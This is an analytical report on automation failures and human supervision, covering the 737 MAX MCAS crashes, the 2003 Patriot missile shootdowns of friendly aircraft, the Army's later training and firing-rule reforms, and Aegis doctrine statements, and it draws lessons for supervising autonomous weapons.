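Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Boeing had added a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the aircraft because its larger engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions. MCAS could act on a single sensor measuring the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle appeared too high, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the nose down. A pilot could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still read high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals before the first crash.

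The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) compares three flights on which a faulty sensor set off the function.

| Flight | Difference between the two sensors | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, previous flight of the accident aircraft | About 20° | Countered several movements, then switched off the stabiliser's motor and adjusted it by hand | Landed |
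| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | About 20° | Countered more than 20 movements, the last few only partly | Crashed, killing 189 |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | About 59° | Switched off the motor with the nose still trimmed down, and later apparently switched it on again | Crashed, killing 157 |

Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", a less severe category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". That rating determined how much protection the design needed. It depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would readily recognise the stabiliser's movement, act immediately to relieve the force on the controls, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser.

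Boeing had pilots test this in a simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would, but the test did not include the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. On the real flights, that sensor also triggered the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The airline crews therefore had to recognise, among several alarms, a problem that the simulator had presented by itself.

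One safe landing in three flights does not support Boeing's assumption that ordinary crews would respond promptly and completely. Even the Lion Air crew that landed safely switched off the motor only after several movements, and the captain switched it on again once before leaving it off. The Ethiopian crew, flying after Boeing and the FAA had told airlines about the procedure, also found the right switches, but by then the aircraft was badly out of trim and hard to hold level. The FAA shared the fault, since Boeing's assumptions were consistent with the agency's requirements and guidance, and the agency approved the assessment.

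### What changed, and how good the evidence is

Investigators asked for changes to training after all these accidents. After Air France 447, the BEA made 41 recommendations on subjects including pilot training, simulators and cockpit ergonomics, and Air France changed its crew training. After Asiana 214, the NTSB (2014) asked the FAA to require better instruction on the 777's autothrottle modes and called for Asiana's pilots to fly by hand more often.

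The evidence for more hand flying is mixed. The psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, varying the level of automation and introducing failures. Inside Science reported that hand-eye skills lasted well, while thinking skills such as keeping track of the aircraft's position were more likely to fade. Bainbridge had expected both to decline. If Casner is right, a pilot can practise landings by hand and still be poor at diagnosing a failure. Training people about automation bias has some experimental support, but the researchers tested students, and did so straight after the lesson.

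The NTSB recommended a low-speed warning that accounts for altitude and engine response time. The 777's existing warning was designed for cruising flight and came too late near the ground. After the MAX crashes, the NTSB (2019) asked for tools to help pilots respond when several alerts appear together. These proposals respond directly to what went wrong, but a display that would have helped one crew may distract another. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from a Georgetown University research centre, compares Airbus's and Boeing's approaches to cockpit design and finds that each has its own risks.

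The best-supported change is to MCAS itself. The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020 with software that compares both sensors, and required simulator training for its pilots. The comparison stops a single false reading from activating MCAS, whether or not the crew understands what is happening. The NTSB also pressed the FAA to re-examine the assumptions about pilots in certification safety assessments, since manufacturers were still using the same process for other aircraft.

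*The ironies of human factors* (2025) makes the more general criticism that training, procedures and design try to control human variability but work only because people adapt. The accident record cannot show how often such adaptation succeeds, because investigators mostly study the flights on which it failed. After the Asiana inquiry, Christopher Hart, the NTSB's acting chairman, said that automation had made aviation safer (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *NTSB*, 2014).

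### What carries over to weapons

The 737 MAX is the most useful precedent for an autonomous weapon with a human on the loop. If the weapon's safety case relies on a supervisor stopping a wrong engagement within ten seconds, somebody should test this with ordinary crews and all the alarms, radio calls and other tracks they would face. The test should also reproduce the cause of the error. A faulty radar reading could corrupt both the weapon's targeting and the supervisor's display, much as one faulty sensor both activated MCAS and set off multiple cockpit warnings.

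Bainbridge's rule that very fast failures need an automatic response is harder to apply to weapons. In many plants the safe automatic response is to shut down, but a weapon has no equally safe default, since holding fire may let a missile through.

Weapon crews are also likely to be at a disadvantage compared with the pilots in these studies. The more experienced pilots in Sarter and Woods's experiment averaged about 8,500 flying hours, whereas the officer at the Vincennes's air-warfare desk had qualified on the job. Drivers supervising automated cars usually have even less preparation. Airline pilots share the danger with their passengers, which gives them a strong reason to catch mistakes, but an air-defence crew that doubts a target may have to accept more danger to itself to spare someone else.

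Aviation also has a better way of learning from failure than armed forces do. International rules require an investigation after civil accidents like these, and the investigators publish their findings. The BEA investigates to improve safety, without apportioning blame. On Air France 447, it worked with representatives of several other countries and recovered the flight recorders from the Atlantic seabed two years after the crash. Fogarty's inquiry had no flight recorder and was less independent. Armed forces can also classify their findings, so crews in another country that uses the same weapon may never hear of a fault in it.

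No enemy was trying to deceive the pilots in these accidents. Ice can block several speed sensors at once, but an opponent can learn which signals a weapon relies on, then jam or imitate them when the crew is busiest. Comparing two sensors protects well against one of them breaking, but much less against an enemy who can feed both the same false data. The crew's experience may also mislead them, because a machine that has been right throughout years of peacetime exercises has not yet been tested against someone trying to deceive it.

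## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Army crews operating Patriot, a ground-based air-defence missile system, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar. Patriot's computers showed missiles where there were only friendly aircraft, and the crews had about a minute or less to discover the error. On the Vincennes, by contrast, people had reported a false altitude for Flight 655 even though the computers showed the correct one.

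### How a Patriot battery works

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and an engagement control station. The station is a compartment on a truck where an officer and an assistant sit side by side at radar screens. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries from its own control centre. In the 2003 war, an air operations centre in Saudi Arabia, under a US Air Force general, had tactical control of all air defence.

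The radar tracks each object, and the computer classifies it by comparing its flight with stored criteria. The lack of an IFF reply also counts towards classifying an object as a hostile missile, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The crew sees the classification as a symbol on the screen. Riggs, who travelled with a Patriot battery as a television reporter, wrote in *Blue On Blue* (2004) that an operator selects a symbol with a joystick and can open a tab of flight data, which shows whether the object is moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft.

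Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with long experience of Patriot, describes the system's two operating modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, the computer helps to prepare the engagement and an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, the operator only supervises, or is "on the loop", so Patriot counts as an autonomous weapon. In either mode, the operator can abort a missile in flight.

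The launchers have a separate setting, and they can fire at "ready" but not on standby. A battery in automatic mode therefore looks safe while all its launchers are on standby, but it will fire at a qualifying track as soon as somebody switches a launcher to "ready".

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among aircraft of every kind, and the Army at first told crews not to use the mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot had to engage ballistic missiles that flew too fast for a person to manage each step. Hawley warned against relying on automatic mode in a 1992 paper, but by his own account he "got nowhere". He mainly objected that the mode was nearly all-or-nothing and gave operators few chances to influence an engagement.

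In 2003 the United States and four allies deployed about 60 Patriot batteries. Their mission was to stop ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense. They had no general air-defence role, but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. They engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The panel counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

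### The Tornado, 23 March

Tornado ZG710 was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait as the second of a pair. It had just begun its descent when a Patriot missile hit it at 2:48 a.m. local time, killing the pilot and the navigator. The battery's crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol showed an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They sent an IFF query, received no reply and fired in self-defence.

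*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) reports that the Patriot battery was in semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop. A 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh from training decided whether to fire, according to Scharre's book *Army of None*.

The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry traced much of the error to earlier decisions. Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. The Tornado's flight path met these criteria as the aircraft began to descend. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

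The battery could query aircraft in Mode 4, an encrypted form of IFF, but the Tornado did not respond. Ground crew had tested the aircraft's Mode 4 equipment successfully before the engines started, yet the board found no firm evidence that it had responded to any query during the flight. The most likely explanation was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery could not try Mode 1, the simpler unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, because it had not loaded the codes. The board thought the missing codes made the accident more likely, although a power failure might have disabled both modes.

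The battery also lacked its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board described the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning apart from its headquarters. This isolation may also explain the missing codes. The board judged that the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with broken IFF if they had had a wider view of the air traffic.

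The crew had about one minute to decide, and they followed rules of engagement that let them fire in self-defence. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had focused on generic threats, with little on false alarms or the weapons Iraq had. If they had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

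The three failures that Scharre counts as independent (the computer's classification, IFF and the human operator) depended heavily on one another. The missing IFF reply contributed to the missile classification, and the operator then judged the track by that classification and by the same missing reply. The board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. If three checks each fail once in 100 cases, all three fail together once in a million cases if they are independent, but much closer to once in 100 if one failure tends to cause the others.

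### An F-16 fires on a Patriot radar, 24 March

The next day, about 30 miles south of Najaf in Iraq, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired an AGM-88 anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt no one, the Associated Press reported. According to the Defense Science Board, the pilot believed the battery was an enemy missile system.

This was a human error made in an aircraft, not one caused by Patriot's classification software, but it shows how poorly the two sides could identify each other. One F-16 pilot quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other* complained that Patriot crews "were locking us up on a regular basis" and was glad they had one radar fewer.

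### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby but leave the system in automatic mode. Hawley thinks they wanted a "second look" before any engagement.

They had reason to be cautious. Before the invasion, Riggs had watched false missile tracks appear on the screens of the 5th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery, in Kuwait. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran into the battalion's operations centre shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. A battery in Jordan had already seen similar false tracks, according to an internal Army report that Riggs quotes, but nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

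Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk from a bombing mission. The battalion was now near Karbala, in central Iraq, where it expected missiles with chemical warheads. An American E-3 radar aircraft was tracking both fighters and had reported them as friendly, according to CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy. Patriot was also tracking them, but as unknown aircraft, and did not link its tracks to the E-3's.

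One battery then reported an incoming ballistic missile, and the battalion's control centre also designated it a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, reported the missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. According to a US Central Command summary quoted in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), these reports made all three crews "increasingly confident". Riggs's sources, most of them unnamed, told him that the second battery, Echo, saw a predicted impact point on its own position, and that the track looked unlike the false ones its crew had seen before.

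The tactical director, the officer controlling the engagement at battalion level, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." A few seconds later the system fired automatically. Echo's screens showed the missile as destroyed, and the soldiers celebrated, not knowing they had killed White.

Analysts disagree about what the radars had detected. CNA concluded that Patriot had misclassified White's aircraft as a ballistic missile. Hawley writes that electromagnetic interference had produced a false missile track. In his account, the Patriot missile turned on its seeker near the predicted target, found nothing there and homed in on White's F/A-18 nearby.

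In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, MIT professor Postol proposed that two similar radars tracking one aircraft can create a "ghost" missile track, which could partly reconcile these accounts. If so, a real aircraft helped to produce the false missile. Agreement between several Patriot radars would then have been poor evidence of a real missile, because the radars could have created the error together. Postol presented this as a guess, and the battalion's data recorders were not working, according to Riggs. In 2018 the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, still listed reducing false tracks among the purposes of a new version of Patriot.

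### Did the battalion know that "ready" meant "fire"?

The tactical director probably did not realise that his order would launch a missile, though the evidence comes mainly from Hawley. Hawley writes that the director wanted only to prepare for an engagement, and either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. Scharre gives the same account, but he relied partly on correspondence with Hawley, so he is not an independent source.

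According to Central Command's summary, as reported by The Washington Post, the command centre instead ordered the launch of two missiles, which implies that somebody meant to fire. CNA's version is consistent with Hawley's description of the mechanism but doesn't establish what the director intended.

Hawley's account is more specific, and he led the Army Research Laboratory team that later studied the shootdowns. A short public summary could easily have described an order that had the effect of firing as an explicit order to fire. But Riggs's sources also described orders to launch at the second F/A-18, which suggests somebody in command was willing to shoot. The director may have misunderstood the effect of his first order and still been prepared to give a firing order moments later. Hawley's account also doesn't make clear what the soldiers at Echo's consoles expected when they carried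 out the order.

If Hawley is right, this was mode confusion, as in the Asiana accident. Putting the launchers on standby was a precaution against automatic firing, but it also made the automatic mode easy to forget. The word "ready" added to the confusion because it sounded like a step before the decision to fire.

An operator could still have aborted the missile after launch. An Army board of inquiry thought there was enough evidence to justify aborting it, and recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley considered this unfair and a clear case of hindsight. Central Command eventually decided against disciplining anyone, although its investigators had found violations of standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The public summary did not describe the violations.

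### Where the inquiries placed the fault

| Inquiry | Equipment and networks | People, training and rules |
|---|---|---|
| RAF board, on the Tornado | Broad missile criteria, failed IFF, missing communications | Self-defence rules, firing doctrine, training, flight routes |
| US Central Command, on the Tornado | Failed IFF | No negligence; the crew followed its rules |
| US Central Command, on the F/A-18 | No explanation of the misidentification | Breaches of launch procedure; no discipline |
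| Defense Science Board, on all three events | Poor IFF, weak links between systems, unsuitable displays and software | Largely automatic procedures and training to trust the software |
| Army Research Laboratory, on the two shootdowns | Automation designed without enough regard for operators | Over-reliance by crews, with roots in training and command |
| Army board, on the two shootdowns | Developers' excessive faith in technology | Rote drills; failure to stop the second engagement |

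The US and British governments emphasized different causes for the loss of the Tornado. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US Defense Department news story, attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's faulty transponder. A British minister's statement in Hansard (2004) also cited the transponder, along with Patriot's wide criteria and weak rules of engagement. The British account is more convincing, because broken transponders are ordinary in war and a safe system has to allow for them.

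The Defense Science Board found problems beyond the individual crews. Encrypted IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had permanently fixed it. Patriot, the E-3s and Aegis ships did not reliably share and match their tracks, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". The panel also thought that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks, but Iraq had fired few missiles and many friendly aircraft were in the air. It recommended giving operators more control.

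Major General Michael Vane, who headed the Army's air-defence branch, asked the Army Research Laboratory to study the crews because he was worried about their "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation". He described the crews' job in an email as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading documents, interviewing people and watching crews train. He described the team's findings in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). The team agreed that crews had relied too heavily on the machine, but also criticised "undisciplined automation", in which designers had automated every function they could and left operators with the rest. The team was careful not to blame the crews too much, since they had done what the Army had trained them to do.

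Vane's two complaints call for different remedies. A lapse of vigilance, meaning that the operator was not paying attention, fits the F/A-18 shootdown better. CNA found that the operator had not been following the available information on the aircraft, including their friendly identification, before the false classification. In the Tornado shootdown, the Patriot crew noticed the track and queried it within the minute they had. Being more alert would not have helped them much without a reason to doubt the answer.

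Hawley is also less hopeful than the Defense Science Board about operator control. He supports it but thinks supervisors need years of practice to exercise it well, and he calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation" in many respects. Bainbridge made a similar argument about industrial plants. The retraining and the restrictions on firing that followed the shootdowns drew on both views.

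Scharre and Hawley describe the shootdowns as "normal accidents", Charles Perrow's term for failures that become inevitable when complex parts interact too quickly for people to intervene. The term fits because, with 41,000 coalition flights and about 60 batteries, even a very rare fault was likely to appear somewhere. But it can make these accidents sound less foreseeable than they were. Exercises had shown that IFF worked poorly, the battery in Jordan had seen false tracks, and one of the Army's own investigators told Hawley that his 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened.

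### Did the crews simply trust the machine?

In *Army of None*, Scharre concludes that people trusted the automation too much in both shootdowns. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* says the RAF inquiry viewed the loss of the Tornado as an error "enabled by the missile's computer routines". The Ministry of Defence's summary of that inquiry, however, lists eight contributory factors and does not single out the software.

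The Patriot crew shot down the Tornado in large part because the Army had taught them to trust the system, and they accepted its classification. They did try to check it, but their only working check appeared to confirm the danger. Opening the flight data might not have helped, because the Tornado's path met the missile criteria. Someone who knew which missiles Iraq had might have noticed that the path was a poor match for any of them, but the crew's training had not covered this.

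Before firing, the crew could have asked battalion headquarters, through the neighbouring battery, whether a friendly aircraft was returning to Ali Al Salem, though an answer might not have come back in the minute available. They could also have held fire for part of that minute, which would probably have saved the Tornado. But they had no way of knowing that the classification would change, and if the missile had been real, they could have been killed while waiting. A rule requiring crews to use the available time before firing would have relied less on a new lieutenant's judgement than the doctrine of engaging early did.

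Simple trust in the system explains the F/A-18 shootdown less well. The battalion's soldiers had been seeing false missile tracks for weeks. One officer wrote daily reports about them, and the battalion commander had angrily demanded an explanation from Raytheon's representative. Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks, so the crews knew the system made mistakes but could not practise recognising them. On 2 April, two batteries and a control centre seemed to provide good confirmation of a missile, but they were all relying on Patriot data.

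The wider record should also have made them doubtful. An operator looking at a missile symbol needs to know how often such symbols are wrong. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft, and even that estimate is too low, because Riggs reported hundreds of false tracks and crews fired at very few of them. The much lower figure of about one in 20,000, from two shootdowns in 41,000 flights, measures the risk per flight instead.

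The battalion had better independent information than the crew that shot down the Tornado, because the E-3 had already identified the two fighters as friendly. An operator who had been tracking the fighters might have noticed a missile appear where an aircraft had been. The tactical director could also have had someone check the flight data before he changed the launchers' status. CNA found that the operator did not examine the track information before giving the order. Riggs's sources said the missiles launched before anyone could check the data.

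Alpha battery, about 100 miles to the south, did make this check. It saw the second F/A-18's classification change from unknown aircraft to ballistic missile. According to Riggs's sources, Alpha's officers had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data, and the aircraft survived. Alpha had more time because it was further from the front, so the comparison is not entirely fair to Echo, but it suggests that the data could reveal the mistake, at least for the second aircraft.

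CNA also lists ways to prevent the F/A-18 shootdown before the final seconds. Planners could have set up protected corridors for returning aircraft, and the E-3's crew could have worked with the Patriot units on a shared picture of the air traffic. Neither measure would have depended on a soldier's judgement while a missile seemed to be falling on his position.

The next day Echo's radar showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the battalion's control centre and had authority to fire on its own, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held their fire. Riggs's sources believed that the tracks were friendly aircraft. If one had been a real missile, the crew could not have reliably picked it out.

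## Training, command and firing rules after 2003

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations in Iraq, barred the batteries from firing without specific permission for each shot, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to get permission, and Hawley wrote that the order in essence "took Patriot out of the fight". Luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to stop. Over the following years, the Army tried to make its crews better at judging the system and to limit what it could do without them.

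### Crews drilled in routines

Drill prepares soldiers well for setting up a Patriot battery or packing it up to move, because the steps always come in the same order, but an air battle has no set order. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's efforts to fit the system to its operators, Hawley (2007) argued that the Army had taught both in much the same way. Crews who were good at the drills believed they were ready for combat, although they had little practice in deciding whether the computer was right. The Army's board of inquiry called the system "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

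The training standards were part of the problem because they covered each task separately. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) warned in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* that a trainee could pass every task and still be "clueless" about fighting the air battle.

Tests before the 2003 Iraq war had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks. Developers assumed that operators would compensate, but nobody checked whether they could, and training courses did not cover the errors. The Army had also cut training after the 1991 Gulf War and put less experienced people at the consoles. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice, even if somebody has to approve each shot.

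### Training time, certification and staffing

Hawley and colleagues compared how long people took to qualify for similar jobs.

| Job | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot officer | About 8 months |
| US Patriot enlisted operator | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot officer | At least 31 months |
| US air traffic controller on long-distance routes | 28 to 40 months |

American enlisted operators spent more than half of their 19-week course on maintenance. Israeli operators trained only on air battles and took regular practical exams, and anyone who failed one came off alert duty automatically. Research on expertise suggested that reaching even entry-level expertise takes about 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time instruction.

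Hawley and colleagues did not claim that either the Israelis or the air traffic controllers trained for the right length of time. They compared training times but not results, so the comparison can't show that Israeli crews misidentify fewer aircraft. The 31 months also include ordinary unit duty and general training for officers. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that the Army had set its course lengths for administrative convenience.

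They proposed certifying crews on whole engagements of known difficulty, with the same standard at the school and in the units. Instructors would be experts with recent experience, and after each exercise they would explain why decisions were right or wrong. Trainees would serve longer apprenticeships, and the Army would have to stop reassigning people just as they became competent.

The exercises also needed to surprise trainees, but a group recognises a scenario and starts to game it after about three uses. If instructors only add the errors of 2003 to the course, trainees will learn them as just another drill. Hawley and colleagues wanted crews to learn which conditions make the computer unreliable and to adjust their trust accordingly, but they were not sure that even well-prepared operators could do this.

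*Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) reports that the Navy had reached similar conclusions after more than ten years of research prompted by the Vincennes incident. One was that better displays could not make up for operators' lack of the knowledge needed to interpret them.

### What the Army adopted

The clearest technical change was a control called Weapon Safe, a safer alternative to the wartime practice of putting launchers on standby. Hawley explained in Armed Forces Journal that with Weapon Safe on, an operator must explicitly consent to each engagement.

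The Army also tested a larger battalion command post, modelled on the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser, so that the decision to fire would no longer rest with two people in a van. The post had to give its crew a better picture of the situation without slowing their decisions. Hawley put the decision time in the Tornado shootdown at less than ten seconds, while the British inquiry reported a minute.

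The Army tested the command post and new software with an operational unit in 2006. The unit completed its training events but missed its performance goals. Mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley, and the Army's evaluators concluded that the software required more operator expertise than the training standard provided. The formal request to release the software mostly left these problems unaddressed. After a later Patriot test, the Pentagon's testing director reached the same conclusion about operator expertise.

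Hawley's team and the Air Defense School then ran a demonstration course for soldiers from a working Patriot unit. It used separate simulators, expert instructors and deliberate practice, meaning closely supervised exercises with frequent feedback. The course went well, and the Army let units acquire the simulators but did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered the most important part. The Army's personnel system also kept moving operators before they had mastered the job.

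In 2017 Hawley credited the Army with accepting that Patriot is sometimes wrong. He reported that commanders had added oversight of firing decisions and that instructors taught trainees to query the computer's classifications. But courses were not substantially longer, and errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script. Scharre had written a year earlier that the Army had corrected the problems behind the shootdowns. Hawley's account is better grounded because he had followed the tests closely, though he was also judging how his own proposals had been received. He gives no error rates, so it is unclear whether retrained crews make fewer mistakes.

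### Weapons control status and automatic mode

An expert crew can still act only within its orders. In American practice, a commander sets one of three weapons control statuses.

| Status | What a crew may fire at |
|---|---|
| Hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a specific order |
| Tight | Only targets positively identified as hostile |
| Free | Any target not positively identified as friendly |

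A friendly aircraft with a broken transponder is much safer under "tight" than under "free". But commanders can set different rules for different kinds of target, so a strict status for aircraft protects only what the crew believes to be an aircraft. It would not have protected the Tornado or the F/A-18 once Patriot had displayed them as missiles.

The protection also depends on what counts as identification. Besides IFF, crews can use safe corridors, routes that commanders reserve for friendly aircraft, often with set heights and times. A crew treats an aircraft that keeps to the corridor as friendly, even if its transponder does not reply. This fails if a damaged aircraft strays from the route or a battery has not received the latest routes. Patriot can also assign identities automatically from a track's position, speed, IFF reply and electronic emissions. If the crew accepts those labels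 unchecked, a "tight" order restricts fire only as much as the computer's criteria do.

Someone must also decide when the machine may fire by itself. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes switching Patriot to automatic mode as trading control, which raises the question of when to hand control over and when to take it back. The Army had partly settled this before the invasion. According to CSET, the Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default, so a crew needed a reason to leave that mode. In 2017, by contrast, the Air Force still held the authority for any Patriot shot. Such rules can make the same battery highly or barely autonomous without any change to its software.

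### Aegis doctrine statements

On an Aegis ship, the crew can make many of these choices in advance by loading "doctrine statements", which are if-then rules for handling tracks. Montgomery (2019), a US Navy commander, explains how they work in *Trust in the Machine*, a paper for the Naval War College. A statement can specify a track's range, bearing, altitude, course, speed, identity and IFF response, and how close it will pass to the ship. Before a deployment, operators write statements for the threats they expect in the region, and they should revise them when the ship moves to another region.

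CSET describes several types of statement. Some send IFF queries or assign identities automatically, and one removes presumed false tracks, such as weather clutter, from the display. "Auto SM" picks out threatening tracks and alerts the crew, who must fire manually. "Auto-Special" fires without further action unless somebody stops it. A captain who approves an Auto-Special statement authorises the ship to attack anything that fits the statement's description, perhaps days before such an object appears.

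The statements can also interact. If one labels every silent track from a certain coast as hostile, and another has the system fire on hostile tracks above a certain speed, together they may apply to an airliner that neither author had in mind. Operators told Montgomery that they distrusted Aegis partly because they did not fully understand these interactions.

The captain has a simpler safeguard in the Fire Inhibit Switch, a key-operated control that disables the missile launchers. Montgomery writes that the Navy normally keeps a person in the loop and that crews expect the captain to decide whether to fire.

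### One track under two settings

In a hypothetical example, a ship detects an object 40 kilometres away, flying low towards it at 250 metres per second and giving no IFF reply. The ship has a doctrine statement covering any low, fast object that approaches within 20 kilometres without giving a friendly IFF reply. The object meets these criteria after 80 seconds.

Under one setting, the statement makes the ship fire. Its missile averages 900 metres per second and reaches the object about 17 seconds later, some 16 kilometres from the ship. Under the other setting, the statement only alerts the crew, who have another 60 seconds to decide before the object is 5 kilometres away. Thirty seconds after the alert, a second ship reports whether it has tracked the object from a friendly aircraft carrier.

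| Setting | The object is a friendly fighter | The object is an enemy missile |
|---|---|---|
| Fire automatically | The ship destroys it about 13 seconds before the report arrives | The ship destroys it, or has time for another shot |
| Alert the crew | The report arrives in time and the crew holds fire | The crew has no confirmation, and may get only one shot |

With the system set to fire automatically, the crew could also save the fighter by intervening during the first 80 seconds, but only if they noticed that it was about to meet the criteria.

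If the second ship never answers, the weapons control status matters more. Under "free", the crew may fire at the last moment. Under "tight", they must hold fire except in self-defence, but an unidentified object flying straight at them makes self-defence easy to claim. A strict status therefore gives little protection if the self-defence exception is wide. A shot fired in self-defence killed the Tornado's crew.

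### Comparing Patriot and Aegis

Patriot and Aegis are similar enough that the Pentagon considered combining their development in the late 1960s. CSET found that they can automate almost the same functions, but that the Army tended to trust the system and the Navy tended to trust the crew. Several qualified sailors may work on identifying one track, whereas two people made a Patriot battery's fire decisions. Montgomery adds that Patriot crews were often junior and had a narrow mission, while a ship's captain faces threats from every direction and could start an international crisis with a mistaken shot.

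Good documentary evidence shows that the two services organised the work differently, but the claim that this made one safer is mostly inference. The analysts draw on two Patriot shootdowns in one short war and on the Vincennes. Only the F/A-18 shootdown involved automatic fire, so the cases do not divide neatly by firing mode. CSET published its comparison in November 2024, a month before another Aegis cruiser shot down an American fighter.

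The Navy was also less consistently cautious about its equipment than the contrast suggests. A 1991 Navy training manual quoted by CSET warned that IFF might malfunction, but told crews who were short of time and had received no correct reply to "assume that the contact is an enemy". CSET and Montgomery both say Aegis had correctly identified Flight 655, but the track still carried the crew's "assumed enemy" label.

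A fair comparison would require data on how many friendly aircraft each system tracked, under what rules, and how often it misidentified them. The Navy's practices are a sensible model for the Army, but in the absence of those figures, nobody has shown how many accidents they would prevent.

### Can good organisations prevent these accidents?

The sociologist Charles Perrow would expect only limited gains from any such reform. His normal-accident theory concerns systems that are complex, so that parts interact in ways nobody planned, and tightly coupled, so that one failure quickly causes the next. Such systems will eventually fail even if their operators are competent and careful.

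Scharre's main example is the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where part of the reactor core melted in 1979. In his account, moisture from a leaking seal shut off the main cooling pumps. The emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have revealed it. A relief valve then stuck open, and its indicator failed too. All this happened within 13 seconds, but operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and more than two hours to find the open one. They could not understand what the plant was doing because several faults, each ordinary by itself, had combined.

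Perrow also saw a conflict in how to manage such systems. Operators need drilled responses because tight coupling leaves no time for discussion, but they also need to improvise because the systems are complex. Patriot crews need both abilities, which helps explain why the Army was reluctant to give up its drills.

High-reliability theory studies organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as air traffic control centres and aircraft carriers. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe found that these organisations study near misses, distrust simple explanations, closely watch front-line work, prepare to recover from errors and let the best-informed person decide, regardless of rank. A manager of air traffic controllers told Hawley and colleagues that 99.9 per cent reliability would mean dozens of noticeable incidents every working day.

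High-reliability theory and Perrow's theory are hard to test against each other, because a long safe period supports the first only until an accident happens, and a single accident supports the second without showing how many others good management prevented. The theories also partly answer different questions, since an organisation can make accidents much rarer without making them impossible. Hawley draws on both, considering accidents like those of 2003 "normal" in Perrow's sense but also faulting Patriot units for falling short of high-reliability standards.

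Scharre applies normal-accident theory to autonomous weapons by asking how much damage a weapon can do before somebody corrects it. Testing and training can make a failure less likely, but an autonomous weapon might repeat the same error until it runs out of ammunition, and others running the same software might fail at the same time. People are less likely to all make the same mistake at once because they differ from one another. In *Army of None*, Scharre treats the Navy's Aegis community as an example of high reliability, but doubts its success would carry over to weapons nobody can supervise, because that success depends on people noticing problems and adapting.

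The Patriot record partly supports him, since Alpha battery held its fire on the night Echo battery fired. But the broader halt took much longer, and it came from an Air Force order rather than a supervisor at a console.

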